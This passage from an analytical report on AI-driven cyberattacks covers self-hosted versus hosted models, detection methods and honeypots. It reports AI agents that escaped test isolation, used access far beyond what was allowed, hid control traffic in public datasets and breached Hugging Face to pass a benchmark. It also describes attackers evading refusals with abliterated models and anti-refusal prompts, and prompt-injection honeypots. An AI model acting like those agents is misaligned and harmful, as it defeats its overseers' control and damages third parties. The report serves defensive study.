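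Guan and colleagues also simplified the theft of computing power. They had only 30 chips for all their experiments, so in the main runs, copies of the worm shared a pool of chips instead of running the model on the machines they had captured. In a separate test with chips physically attached, the worm set up the model and a new copy of itself in 68.8% of 32 attempts. The worm may therefore have spread faster in the main runs than it would in a real outbreak, particularly at the start, when only one or two captured machines could run the model.

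The worm also depended on carefully designed software around the model. Small models tend to lose track of long tasks and know less about specialised techniques, so the researchers divided the work into stages and gave the model relevant information at each one. They have withheld the details, so an attacker would need the expertise to build something similar, even with cheap or stolen hardware.

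### Models on home computers

Puri, a researcher at the think tank RAND, studied models with fewer than 30 billion weights. At 4 bits per weight, such a model takes up at most 15 GB, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Puri collected test results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to reach a given score had fallen sharply, by about tenfold in a year for one fairly low score.

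Puri then estimated the computing power needed to repeat past campaigns of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and faked images. Puri broke each campaign into tasks, such as writing a post or producing a few seconds of speech, and measured how much work each task took on a V100, an older NVIDIA chip. The length and quality of the material were uncertain, so Puri ran the calculation many times with different values.

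Nearly all the campaigns were possible on consumer hardware. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would have covered even the highest estimates. But the study measured whether a computer could produce enough material, not whether the material would fool anyone. Puri accepts that models this small are not yet proven good enough for all the campaigns, and that developers may have tuned some models to score well on tests. The evidence is better for some of the tasks. In one experiment Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion weights were more politically persuasive than a human control group.

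In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best available six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that the real delay might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests than large ones.

Epoch AI's newer *Open-weight models* lists an average lag for open-weight models of any size of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The best of these models are far too big for a gaming card, so home users will usually wait longer for the same abilities. If the August 2025 pattern still holds, a model running on a gaming card in December 2026 can match the general test scores of leading models from between December 2025 and June 2026.

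Matching those scores would not make a small model as good at hacking, because the general tests Epoch AI used contain nothing like AISI's 32-step break-in. A small model may answer exam questions as well as last year's best model and still fail partway through a network break-in.

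## What attackers have been observed doing

At least one attacker has moved to self-hosted models because hosted ones refused to help. He worked from Taiwan and used a set of AI agents called BOSSAI against organisations in 11 countries. Other people have tried to run attack agents on strangers' model servers. But many of the attackers that security and AI companies described in 2026, including groups linked to the Russian and North Korean governments, still used hosted models.

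### BOSSAI

*BOSSAI*, published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes a hacking operation that one person ran with 12 AI agents. Some agents built and maintained the operation's servers, while others looked for weaknesses and attacked. The operation targeted hundreds of organisations, including emergency services, banks, universities and military systems.

The agents took data or got into systems at about ten of these organisations, in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand, according to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026). They copied fire and ambulance dispatch records for seven districts of Taipei. They also found a fire-department platform that let anyone view patients' heart readings and video from ambulances. It is less clear whether they took that material, because Acronis says in its summary that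 the attacker stole medical data, but in its detailed account of the platform says only that the records were exposed.

The operator used commercial models to build his infrastructure, but they refused to find or exploit weaknesses. Chinese open-source models also refused, and their replies included lectures on the law. He therefore ran the attacks almost entirely on "abliterated" models, which are open-weight models altered to remove their refusals.

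These models ran locally, so no model provider received the attack prompts, though the operator may have rented the machine from a compute provider. Acronis says the models were short of computing resources, which suggests he had much less computing power than an eight-chip server provides.

The local models gave him privacy, but they were less effective than commercial ones and often made mistakes. The agents could not communicate with each other, so he had to copy and paste output between them. They also produced more information than one person could easily handle. Because he had told them not to bother him, they made some decisions he might not have liked, such as skipping a Honduran military base as outside their task.

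BOSSAI is good evidence that an attacker can do real damage without a provider's help, at least against poorly protected targets. It is weaker evidence about how much the AI contributed, since the operator did much of the work himself and most of the organisations he targeted appear to have kept him out.

Acronis, not a provider, uncovered the attacks when it found the operator's server, which its researchers first took for a badly configured development machine. The server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations, the operator's commands and the stolen data. If the operator had secured it, Acronis might never have learned where his models ran.

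Taiwanese investigators have since identified three suspects in the theft of ambulance data and detained two of them, according to Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI*. The investigators suspect the data went to funeral homes. Acronis is highly confident that one person ran BOSSAI, so some of the suspects may have had another role, such as selling the data.

### Attack agents on other people's servers

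Decoy model servers have caught several people trying to use other people's hardware for hacking. Zenity Labs' sensors recorded three such cases between March and May 2026, including the agent targeting a French auction site. That agent's instructions were to work for at least 2,000 steps, and repeated commands to try again suggested that a person was steering it.

A second operator sent a Zenity decoy a list of 150 hacking tools but no target and was probably testing whether the server would work. The third connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to Zenity's server instead of OpenAI's and gave it instructions meant to discourage refusals. The requests accidentally included the name of a software project, which Zenity traced to an anonymous account that probably belonged to the operator.

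In the summer of 2026, Symantec, another security company, found an agent with more ambitious goals. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent had about 74 tools. Its instructions were to find new targets, steal databases and passwords, and install software that mines cryptocurrency. It could take up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

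These cases show that attackers want to use hijacked servers, but not that they have completed attacks with them. Zenity blocked the attempt on the auction site, and Symantec's decoy did not carry out the instructions it received. Symantec also logged more than 127,000 outside requests, but that figure is of little use for judging how common such attacks are, because most of the requests came from people or programs checking what the server offered or trying stolen keys.

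A hijacked server may not hide the attacker from model providers. Symantec's agent also looked for gateways, programs that pass a company's requests to models it pays for. An attacker who takes over a gateway can use those models at the company's expense, but the provider still receives every prompt and may notice a change in the company's usage. The provider would then have to work out that the company was the victim, not the attacker.

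Other intruders may not want the models at all. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Microsoft researchers Gund and Maniath (2026) examined attacks on exposed gateways in which intruders stole login details and mined cryptocurrency. A company that finds an intruder on its AI server therefore can't assume the intruder was running an attack agent.

Unlike an attacker's own machine, a hijacked server has an owner with a reason to stop the misuse. The owner pays for the electricity or the hosted model's tokens, and may become a suspect if an investigator traces the attack. Long-running agents also give the owner many chances to notice the misuse, since an agent that takes 2,000 steps sends the server about 2,000 requests.

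### Agents running on hosted models

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai, China, who combined a free agent program called Hermes with a DeepSeek model. The agent sent its requests to DeepSeek's own service, although DeepSeek releases its models' weights and the operator could have looked for private hardware to run one.

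In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent chose a product to attack and failed, then surveyed ten product families and switched to a more promising target. It failed there too, because the systems it reached required a login. The operator had more success working by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 servers. Together, the operator and the agent tried to attack more than 460 targets.

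This operation was discovered when the agent, following a command from the operator, accidentally exposed all of the operator's files on the internet, including login keys, target lists and records of the agent's sessions. Until then the operator had been fairly careful, deleting some attack files after use and limiting the records that one AI tool kept.

The operator had also tried American models through a service that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused the requests that broke its rules. Before Unit 42 shared its findings, OpenAI had also disabled an account it believed was part of the campaign. But the operator needed only one provider that would let the work continue, and Unit 42 mentions no action by DeepSeek, which received the prompts for the main campaign and could also have intervened.

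An attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 used the same Hermes program, but where the model ran is less clear. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. The operation then spread to the nuclear safety agency and seven energy companies. CyberScoop notes that the operation still needed significant human work.

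The Israeli security company Dream discovered this attack from an online archive of 1,395 files. The attackers may not have hosted everything themselves, even though TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* called the attack "fully open source". Hermes and OpenClaw, the other agent program they used, are only the software around a model, and the Zhuhai operator's case shows that Hermes works with a hosted model.

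### Groups linked to governments

Several groups linked to governments used hosted models in 2026, even though governments can afford private hardware. Anthropic found a Russian-speaking group using Claude to spy on more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used Claude to help choose targets, build malicious software, run phishing campaigns and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group.

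The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test code for exploiting them. It also reports that APT27, a Chinese group, used Gemini to help develop software that probably managed a network for hiding where its attacks came from.

These groups may also run models privately. The China-linked GTG-1002 group used Claude for its 2025 campaign, but Anthropic could not have seen any work the group did on other machines. A state might use a hosted model for routine programming but keep its most sensitive operations on its own hardware, because a prompt that names a target would reveal some of the government's interests to the provider.

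Some public evidence suggests that people working for a state have hosted their own models. It comes from status reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit. The reports described influence campaigns rather than break-ins, and OpenAI had only the operators' account of what they were doing.

The attack on Taiwan's government is not good evidence of a state cluster either. Dream based its case for a Chinese link partly on operator notes written in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China. Tenable thinks the attacker was most likely a contractor close to the state or a patriotic hacker, but considers direct state sponsorship almost as likely. Even if a state was responsible, that would not show that it ran the model in its own data centre.

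| Case | Where the model ran | How the case came to light |
|---|---|---|
| BOSSAI | Locally, on a machine the operator controlled | Acronis found the operator's server |
| Three agents on decoy servers | Attackers tried to use Zenity's servers | Zenity recorded their requests |
| Cryptocurrency-mining agent | Attackers tried to use Symantec's server | Symantec recorded their requests |
| Zhuhai operator | DeepSeek's hosted service | The agent exposed the operator's files |
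| Attack on Taiwan's government | Unclear | Dream found an online archive |
| Russian-speaking espionage group | Anthropic's hosted service | Anthropic investigated misuse of Claude |

### Why attackers stay with hosted models

Attackers use hosted services partly because the models are better. BOSSAI's operator turned to local models only after other models refused, and found them less reliable. Another criminal, whom Anthropic tracked in 2026, tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased version of Claude and attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. Every attempt to access the unreleased model failed, but the effort suggests that downloadable models did not meet the attacker's needs.

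Attackers don't always get the best hosted model, however. The hacking cases in Anthropic's September report involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, not the more capable Fable and Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. In practice, hosted services therefore give attackers less of an advantage than a comparison between the best closed and open-weight models would suggest.

Hosted models are also much cheaper for occasional work. For the price of the eight H200 chips that GLM-5.2 needs, an attacker could pay for roughly 4,700 runs of the hosted model on AISI's simulated company network. An attacker who already owns suitable chips, or needs them for something else, would save less by using a hosted model.

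Some attackers avoid even the hosted price by using stolen API keys. According to Anthropic, one criminal group used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The criminal who wanted the unreleased Claude model switched to a victim's keys as soon as they became available.

Bans are less of a threat to attackers who can replace lost accounts, and an attacker who can do so in minutes has little reason to buy and maintain a server. Google Threat Intelligence Group found attackers using automated systems to register new accounts, exploit free trials and get anonymous access to premium models. Attackers can also move between companies. Cybersecurity Dive, reporting on Google's September findings, describes one who used a program to switch between Claude, Gemini and Codex.

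Hosted models are convenient for malware operators, too. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android app, sends Gemini a description of what is on a phone's screen and uses the answer to decide what to tap. The app's operators could have sent the same request to their own server, but they would have had to keep a model running there to serve the infected phones. Because they used Gemini, Google could act against them, and it disabled the accounts and other resources they were using for the attack.

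Criminals' descriptions of their tools can be misleading. The February edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers Xanthorox, a hacking tool that its sellers presented as an independent model but that relied on commercial ones. Another group, which Anthropic investigated, sold cheap access to "Claude" and secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. A buyer may not know which company is receiving the prompts, or whether a model provider is involved at all.

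### Why self-hosted attacks may go unreported

A provider's report on misuse of its models can't show how many attackers work without them. For instance, the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied all belonged to people using Claude. Some of those people may also have run private models, but the sample could not include attackers who used only private models.

Providers' reports don't show how many attackers have moved to their own hardware, because every attack in them involves a hosted model. Suppose that attackers use AI agents in 1,000 break-ins in a year, and that providers catch and report a tenth of those that use hosted models. The providers will report 90 break-ins if 900 use hosted models, and 50 if only 500 do. Readers don't know how many break-ins took place or what share the providers caught, so they can't work out from the number reported how many used hosted models.

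Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its September report covers the most notable and novel activity it found, not typical misuse. This is a sensible way to warn people about new methods, but it makes the number of cases in each report a poor measure of how quickly attackers are adopting those methods. In its work on influence operations, Anthropic also says it cannot observe a campaign after it goes live and has to rely on outside research to learn what happened.

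Security companies that investigate attacks from the outside avoid some of this bias but have their own. BOSSAI, the Zhuhai operation and the attack on Taiwan's government all became public because somebody found the attackers' files. Attackers who protect their files well are much less likely to appear in these companies' reports. So the trouble BOSSAI's operator had with local models may be a poor guide to what a well-funded, careful group can do with them.

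Decoy servers have a different limitation. They attract people looking for somebody else's hardware, so they will miss anyone who already has enough of their own. Hijacking attempts could fall because attackers have given up on private models or because they have bought better machines.

Even when investigators can tell that an attacker used AI, they may not know which model. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described criminals who had planned to use a previously unknown software flaw in a mass attack. Google had high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw because of the style of the criminals' code, which included an invented severity score. Google did not believe the model was Gemini, but did not name another. The code could have come from another company's service or from a model on the criminals' own computer.

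If self-hosted attacks were very common and the attackers were often careless, security researchers would probably have found more cases like BOSSAI. But the shortage of reported cases is little evidence against a small number of skilled attackers. One security expert quoted by Tenable said the attack on Taiwan was not the first AI-driven attack on a government but "the first one we've heard about."

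### What better evidence would look like

Companies that investigate break-ins could produce a more reliable estimate from victims' cases. They could take a random sample and record whether an AI agent was involved, which model it used and where the model ran. They would need to allow "unknown" as an answer and publish how often they gave it. Otherwise, the results would leave out the attacks with the least evidence, which probably include many of the self-hosted ones.

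Model providers could then search their records for the same attacks, using the times and the victims' names. If investigators found signs of an agent in 100 break-ins and the providers correctly matched 60 of them to activity on their services, at most 40 were carried out without a provider's model. The number could be lower, since some attackers might have used providers that did not take part or kept no records. Attackers in some of the 60 might also have used a private model for part of the work.

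The Russian espionage campaign shows that this kind of matching is possible. In July 2026, Microsoft described how attackers were stealing data and delivering malware through hotel Wi-Fi. Anthropic later connected the method to the group it had found using Claude. Microsoft could describe what happened to the victims, and Anthropic could see how the group had used AI to prepare and run the campaign.

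Attackers' computers would provide the best evidence about individual cases. Police who seize a machine can look for model files, prompt records and the chips that ran the model, and can check whether the attacker also paid for a hosted service. They could also establish whether the attacker owned, rented or hijacked the hardware. Cases that led to arrests would not be representative, because police are more likely to catch attackers who are careless or within their reach.

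Researchers would also need to repeat the same survey over several years. Interest in AI-driven attacks is growing, so public reports could increase even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same. A rising share of self-hosted models in random samples of break-ins would be much stronger evidence that attackers were leaving hosted services.

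## Detecting and disrupting attacks from the target's side

An attacker can keep a model and its prompts on private hardware, but the attack has to reach somebody else's network. It can leave traces on that network, with the companies that carry the traffic, and with the owner of any machine the attacker uses as a relay.

Defenders can see the break-in and the attacker's movements inside the network, but not the work done on the attacker's own machines. An attacker can study a copy of the target's software at home for weeks and build an exploit, and the target's logs will contain nothing until the exploit arrives. After the break-in, an agent can sort through the stolen files in private.

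### Traces in the target's logs

Most steps in a break-in look harmless on their own. An agent that has taken over a web server might list its files, open a settings file, copy a password and log in to a database. An administrator could do any of this on a normal day, and Irregular thinks the commands in the GTG-1002 campaign would have resembled those of a busy engineer. The sequence is more revealing, as it is in a model provider's records. A web server has little reason to read a password and use it on another machine two seconds later. Irregular also suggests watching the order in which tools run and looking for checks that confirm an exploit worked, such as a command that shows which account the new session belongs to.

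Failed attempts are another clue, and the Toronto researchers' worm made many of them. Guan and colleagues say small models tend to retry exploits that have already failed, or try to gain administrator rights before they have any access. A human expert would rarely make these mistakes, so they could help a defender recognise an agent. They will probably become less common as models improve.

Agents also work quickly and without breaks, but so do ordinary scripts, and many companies now run their own AI agents. Mittelsteadt and colleagues warn that an attacking agent could blend in with these scripts and agents and keep its activity below the level that triggers an alarm. Pausing between steps slows the attack but adds little expense when the attacker already owns the hardware.

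An attacker usually has to send instructions to captured machines and get results back, which security specialists call command and control. Ukraine's computer emergency team found an early AI version in June 2025, when Russian state-sponsored hackers used malware called LAMEHUG that got commands from a language model as it ran. Malware like this has to connect to a model somewhere, and a hospital's billing computer that suddenly contacts one may stand out. The Toronto worm was somewhat less exposed because it ran its model on captured machines inside the network, where the traffic would not pass through a firewall at the edge. But installing a model that way can mean copying tens of gigabytes onto a machine and keeping its chip busy, and the owner might notice either.

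Defenders also have to find these clues among a huge amount of normal activity, so two mediocre signals together can be much more useful than either alone. Suppose a company records a million sessions a day, ten of which belong to an attacker. A rule that catches 90% of the attacker's sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will produce nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Checking those alerts with a second, independent rule that also catches 90% of the attacker's sessions but wrongly flags 1% of the others would leave about eight real alerts and ten false ones.

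Even a small chance of detection at each step adds up over a long attack. If a break-in takes 20 steps and each has a 2% chance of exposing the attacker, the attacker has a 67% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.98^20). Raising the chance of exposure to 5% a step cuts this to 36%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that somebody acts on the alarm in time.

### Why fixed signatures fail

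A signature is a fixed pattern that security software scans for, such as a known malicious file or the address of a server used in an earlier attack. Mittelsteadt and colleagues point out that every machine infected by a conventional worm runs the same code, so one signature can stop the attack everywhere.

An agent can write different code for each machine, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, so a signature from one victim may not match anything at the next. Defenders who wait for signatures from earlier victims may therefore get little protection from them.

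The attacker's goals are harder to vary, because almost any intruder who wants valuable data has to find it, gain access to it and get it out. Elastic, which sells security software, matched each stage of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face to detection rules it already offered. It did this after the attack, so its analysis does not show that the rules would have produced a clear warning at the time. But the general idea is plausible. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) describes the attack as a classic pattern in which the agent set up a control channel, explored the network, gained more privileges, took data and cleaned up after itself.

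Researchers are also trying to recognise the attacker's software from its behaviour. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) is about identifying both the model behind an attack and its harness, the software that turns a model into an agent. If the model turned out to be closed, investigators would know which company to ask for records, but if it were open-weight, they would still not know whether it ran at a hosting company or on the attacker's own hardware.

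### Honeypots

A honeypot is a decoy system that nobody has a legitimate reason to use. Almost any contact with it is suspicious, so it produces far fewer false alarms than a rule applied to normal traffic.

In late 2024, Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for AI agents by setting up honeypots, which were vulnerable-looking servers at ten internet addresses in various countries (*LLM Agent Honeypot*, 2024). The servers' replies contained prompt injections, instructions meant to redirect a language model. A model may follow an unusual instruction that a simple script will ignore. A person might follow it too, so the researchers also measured response time, since a model can usually read and answer faster than a human.

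The first results from Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* covered 813,202 interactions, six of which might have come from AI agents. Later results, with data up to December 2025, covered 16,629,593 interactions. Fourteen of these, from only seven internet addresses, passed the prompt-injection test and were counted as coming from potential AI agents. Three of the 14 also passed the timing test.

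Fewer than one interaction in a million therefore looked like an AI agent. *Hunting for AI Hackers*, a write-up of the project's first three months, concluded that such agents existed but that criminals were only beginning to use them for mass hacking, which was reasonable at the time. The later count is weaker evidence that agents remained rare, because developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection, and the count misses agents that ignore the injected instruction. The servers also attracted mainly automated attacks on random machines, and an attacker using an agent to target a particular company would have no reason to visit them.

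Honeypots can also waste an attacker's time. *Perry* (2025), a study of cyber deception, tested an attacker based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet against a network with and without decoys. The attacker stole data in two of ten trials without decoys. In 30 trials across three arrangements of decoys, it stole nothing and directed about 90% of its commands at the decoys.

The second result is more convincing than the first. Even if decoys made no difference, there would be about a 6% chance that both successful thefts would fall among the ten trials without decoys, and the model was weak enough to fail most of the time anyway. The second result, that 90% of commands were wasted, is a large effect. If an attack needs the same number of useful commands with or without decoys, it would take ten times as long, and each contact with a decoy would give defenders another chance to catch the attacker.

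A newer design moves attackers away from the real system. In *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026), a language model reads an application's source code and plans suitable decoys before the application goes online. When a visitor's behaviour confirms an attack, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application, so even a working exploit damages only the copy. In one set of experiments, no attacker compromised a real target, and every success the researchers confirmed was against the copy. The approach depends on the router identifying attackers correctly, since a mistake could send a customer to the copy or leave an attacker on the real application.

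Such experiments can easily overstate how much decoys help. Replacing a real server that has a weak password with a decoy also removes the weak password, and this may be what stops the attack. *Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare decoys with an equally well-secured network that has none. Its own experiments include that comparison and use fake systems and a canary credential, a fake login that triggers an alarm when somebody uses it. They avoid prompt injection, so the defence doesn't rely on a weakness of a particular model.

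Stronger agents may learn to avoid decoys. A fixed script may keep attacking a honeypot it has selected, but *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (2026) points out that an agent can notice signs of deception and decide that the machine is not worth more effort. *Say Shibboleth* cites an attack agent that correctly identified 97% of open-source honeypots when its prompt listed specific clues to look for, compared with 19% without them.

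That is a serious problem for widely used honeypots, whose code an attacker can study in advance. Decoys built for one company would be harder to describe in a prompt. Agents may also fail to avoid traps they recognise. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites work in which agents said they recognised traps but continued to act on them. Excessive caution would also hurt attackers, since an agent that skips every suspicious machine will sometimes skip a real one. Decoys will therefore probably remain useful against stronger agents, but the 90% figure from early 2025 is a poor guide to how useful they will be.

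### The Hugging Face breach

The attack on Hugging Face is unusually well documented because both Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose agents carried it out, published detailed accounts. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability on ExploitGym with some safeguards turned off, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on difficult tasks escaped this isolation and looked for information that would help them pass.

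The agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, the service that supplied them with software packages. They then took over a test application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and launched further attacks from it. On 11 July they uploaded a dataset to Hugging Face that exploited the way its servers processed files. This exposed the servers' passwords, and the agents soon found a way to run commands on the servers. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

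They also hid their control traffic in a public Hugging Face dataset. A script on the captured machines fetched commands from the dataset every five seconds and uploaded the results there. Connections to Hugging Face are normal on the company's own network, so a list of suspicious addresses would not have helped detect the traffic. Defenders might have noticed the timing, because a request every five seconds comes to more than 17,000 a day from each machine.

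Hugging Face found the attack with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The system connected several alerts, none of which was decisive alone. The agents had moved through the company's network over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day. This change suggests that a slow human response may have been part of the problem.

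Hugging Face then used AI to reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. After hosted models refused the work, it ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, which also helped to decode most of the agents' encrypted code. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. This is good advice for a company that already owns AI servers, but a small business would probably have to rely on a security firm.

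Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) counts 17,613 actions between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour, day and night. But Hugging Face could not have compiled this whole record from its own logs. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's explanation that it recovered some of the agents' logs from the launchpad while stopping the attack and matched them to its own. A deliberate attacker could keep such logs on a private machine, where no victim would find them.

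Hugging Face also could not tell which model had attacked it. Its chief executive said later that the attack's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI developer, according to Palmer (2026), in *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*. The two companies took several days to realise that they were investigating the same incident:

| Date in July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
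|---|---|---|
| 9–13 | Agents attacked its systems | Had not noticed the attack |
| 16 | Disclosed the break-in without knowing which model was responsible | Had not yet connected its agents to the break-in |
| 17 | Received OpenAI's enquiry | Asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 | Continued its investigation | Received an alert about unusual use of internal credentials |
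| 20 | Confirmed that OpenAI's evidence matched its own | Found Hugging Face passwords among files its agents had stored |
| 21 | Worked with OpenAI on the investigation | Announced that its own models were responsible |

Seeing what a model does is not much use if nobody recognises that it matters. OpenAI had the model, the hardware and the agents' records, yet an outside company detected the break-in first (OpenAI, 2026). One earlier warning came on 27 June, when an alert led staff to a test in which agents were scanning OpenAI's internal network, but the people on call decided the test did not need to stop.

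For Hugging Face, the attack was much like one from a self-hosted model, because an unknown party was running agents on machines that no independent provider could monitor. Hugging Face still found and stopped the agents. This is encouraging evidence that targets can detect such attacks themselves, though Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most organisations.

The accident is weaker evidence about what criminals can do now, because an unreleased OpenAI research model, which nobody outside the company could download, drove most of the attack. The agents also had a great deal of computing power. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 of them took part and coordinated on an improvised message board. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable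 abilities soon.

A deliberate attack would also look different. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test, and the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently related to it. A ransomware group would have looked for data it could sell or lock. The agents also sometimes got in each other's way, and one reported that another group's control traffic was blocking its own. A criminal could run fewer agents, direct them more carefully and tell them to move slowly. The accident is therefore better evidence of how far capable agents can get than of how easy a careful attacker would be to notice.

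### Sharing evidence between victims

OpenAI and Hugging Face worked out who was responsible by comparing passwords, server names and account names. When an attacker hosts the model privately, no second company will come forward with matching evidence. The remaining evidence is spread among victims, internet providers and the owners of relay machines, and each may have too little to recognise a campaign.

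Organisations already share threat intelligence as lists of malicious files and addresses, but these lists go out of date quickly when an agent can rewrite its tools and change relays. Descriptions of an attacker's behaviour may stay useful for longer. For example, a warning that an attacker is sending commands through public datasets could help another company even if the dataset and the code have changed.

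Mittelsteadt and colleagues want governments and companies to set up an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, where model providers, cloud companies and other firms would pool evidence and coordinate their response. Existing sharing groups often cover one industry or country, while agents could attack many industries and countries at once. The researchers also propose a standard format for alerts about AI agents, so recipients can compare and act on them faster. Both ideas would work best against attackers who use several providers. Against a self-hosted model, the exchange would depend much more on evidence from victims.

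They also propose giving legitimate agents a digital identity that they would have to present to operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies. An attacker would not volunteer for this, but the operator could then treat unidentified agents with more suspicion. The attacker's best response might be to steal an identity or make the agent look like a human user, so the operator would still need to monitor behaviour.

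Companies may be reluctant to share evidence of an attack because their logs may contain customers' data and working passwords, and because admitting a break-in may lead to lawsuits. Small organisations may have no one to read the warnings they receive. The best evidence from a campaign can therefore remain with a victim that doesn't understand its value.

### Taking away the attacker's infrastructure

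A victim can remove an intruder by closing stolen accounts, replacing passwords and rebuilding machines, as Hugging Face did, but the attacker's model keeps running. OpenAI could go further because it controlled the hardware. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind the attack and moved the model's weights to restricted storage. Anyone else would have had to seize or disable the machines to stop the model.

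Police and security companies can still go after the parts of an operation that lie outside the attacker's premises, for example by seizing the servers and web addresses the attacker uses to reach victims. In February 2024, police from several countries seized 34 servers and the website of LockBit, then one of the most active ransomware groups. LockBit had a new site running within a week. Seizures like this can produce valuable evidence and disrupt a criminal business, but an attacker who has the model and its software on a private machine can rent new servers and start again.

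A court can also authorise the police to remove malware from victims' computers. In August 2023 the FBI took control of the Qakbot botnet, a network of more than 700,000 infected machines. It redirected their traffic to its own servers, which sent them a program to uninstall the malware. This worked because the infected machines all accepted commands through the same system. An adaptive worm may have no such system, and Guan and colleagues designed theirs to survive the loss of any one machine. Removal also requires the police to change files on computers without their owners' consent, and it leaves other malware in place.

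Tracing payments can work even when defenders can't reach the attacker's model. After the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, the US Justice Department traced the ransom through public bitcoin records and recovered about $2.3 million. Investigators can also trace payments for relay servers. But spies don't need a ransom, and attackers who have bought their own hardware don't have to pay a model provider or cloud company for computing, which leaves fewer payments to trace.

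Internet providers and companies can block traffic to addresses an attacker uses, but this can be hard to do without harming other people. The OpenAI agents used public websites for sharing text and taking screenshots, as well as Hugging Face itself, and blocking all of those would have affected many legitimate users. Microsoft had this problem in 2014, when a US court let it take control of web addresses belonging to the company No-IP because criminals were using some of them to control malware. The operation also cut off large numbers of ordinary customers, and Microsoft soon returned the addresses.

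Some researchers have tried turning the attacker's agent against its operator. *Optional Traps* describes Mantis, a system of decoys that uses prompt injection to confuse an attacking agent or strike back at it. This might work against a self-hosted model that no court could order anyone to switch off. But if the agent is running on a hijacked machine, the counterattack might damage another victim's property. Mantis would also become less effective as models got better at resisting prompt injection.

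National borders limit most of these measures. A US judge cannot order a Russian or Chinese data centre to hand over a server, and American police need local help to enter the building. A government that is protecting the attacker will not provide that help. Investigators can still charge suspects, freeze money that passes through cooperative countries and seize relays there, but these steps do not give them access to the computer that runs the model.

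In August 2026 the US government moved towards using private companies for operations abroad. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes a presidential memorandum that orders a programme in which authorised companies would conduct cyber surveillance and attacks under federal control. Their targets would be foreign groups that commit cybercrime against Americans or US interests. The programme treats such a group as a permissible target unless intelligence agencies provide clear evidence that it is part of a foreign government or wholly under its direction.

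This might allow action against criminals whom foreign police refuse to arrest. It would do less about a government's own data centre, which is also the hardest case for provider-based detection. It also risks mistakes with people in between, such as contractors who work partly for a state. The memorandum prohibits operations that are likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force under international law. Just Security warns that keeping an operation within such limits is difficult, especially if an AI agent carries it out with little supervision. It recommends testing these agents on simulated networks first, keeping records that nobody can alter, and making sure operators can shut the agents down.

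Investigators may also misidentify the source of an attack. Schneier suggested that the accident would have become an international crisis if the agents that attacked Hugging Face had belonged to a Chinese company. For several days, Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were. The launchpad belonged to an uninvolved Modal customer, so a quick counterattack would have hurt another victim and left OpenAI's agents running.

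## Hardening targets before capabilities spread

Defenders who can't switch off an attacker's model can still fix the weaknesses it would exploit. They have some time to do this, because new hacking abilities usually appear first in closed models. Anthropic tried to use that time in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations, which searched their own software for flaws. The organisations found flaws much more easily than they could fix them.

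### Preparation time and the adaptation buffer

Preparation time starts when a closed model first has a dangerous ability and ends when people can download an open-weight model that has it too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained why such a gap tends to appear. They describe how money spent on training turns into performance:

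p = f_a(f_h(i))

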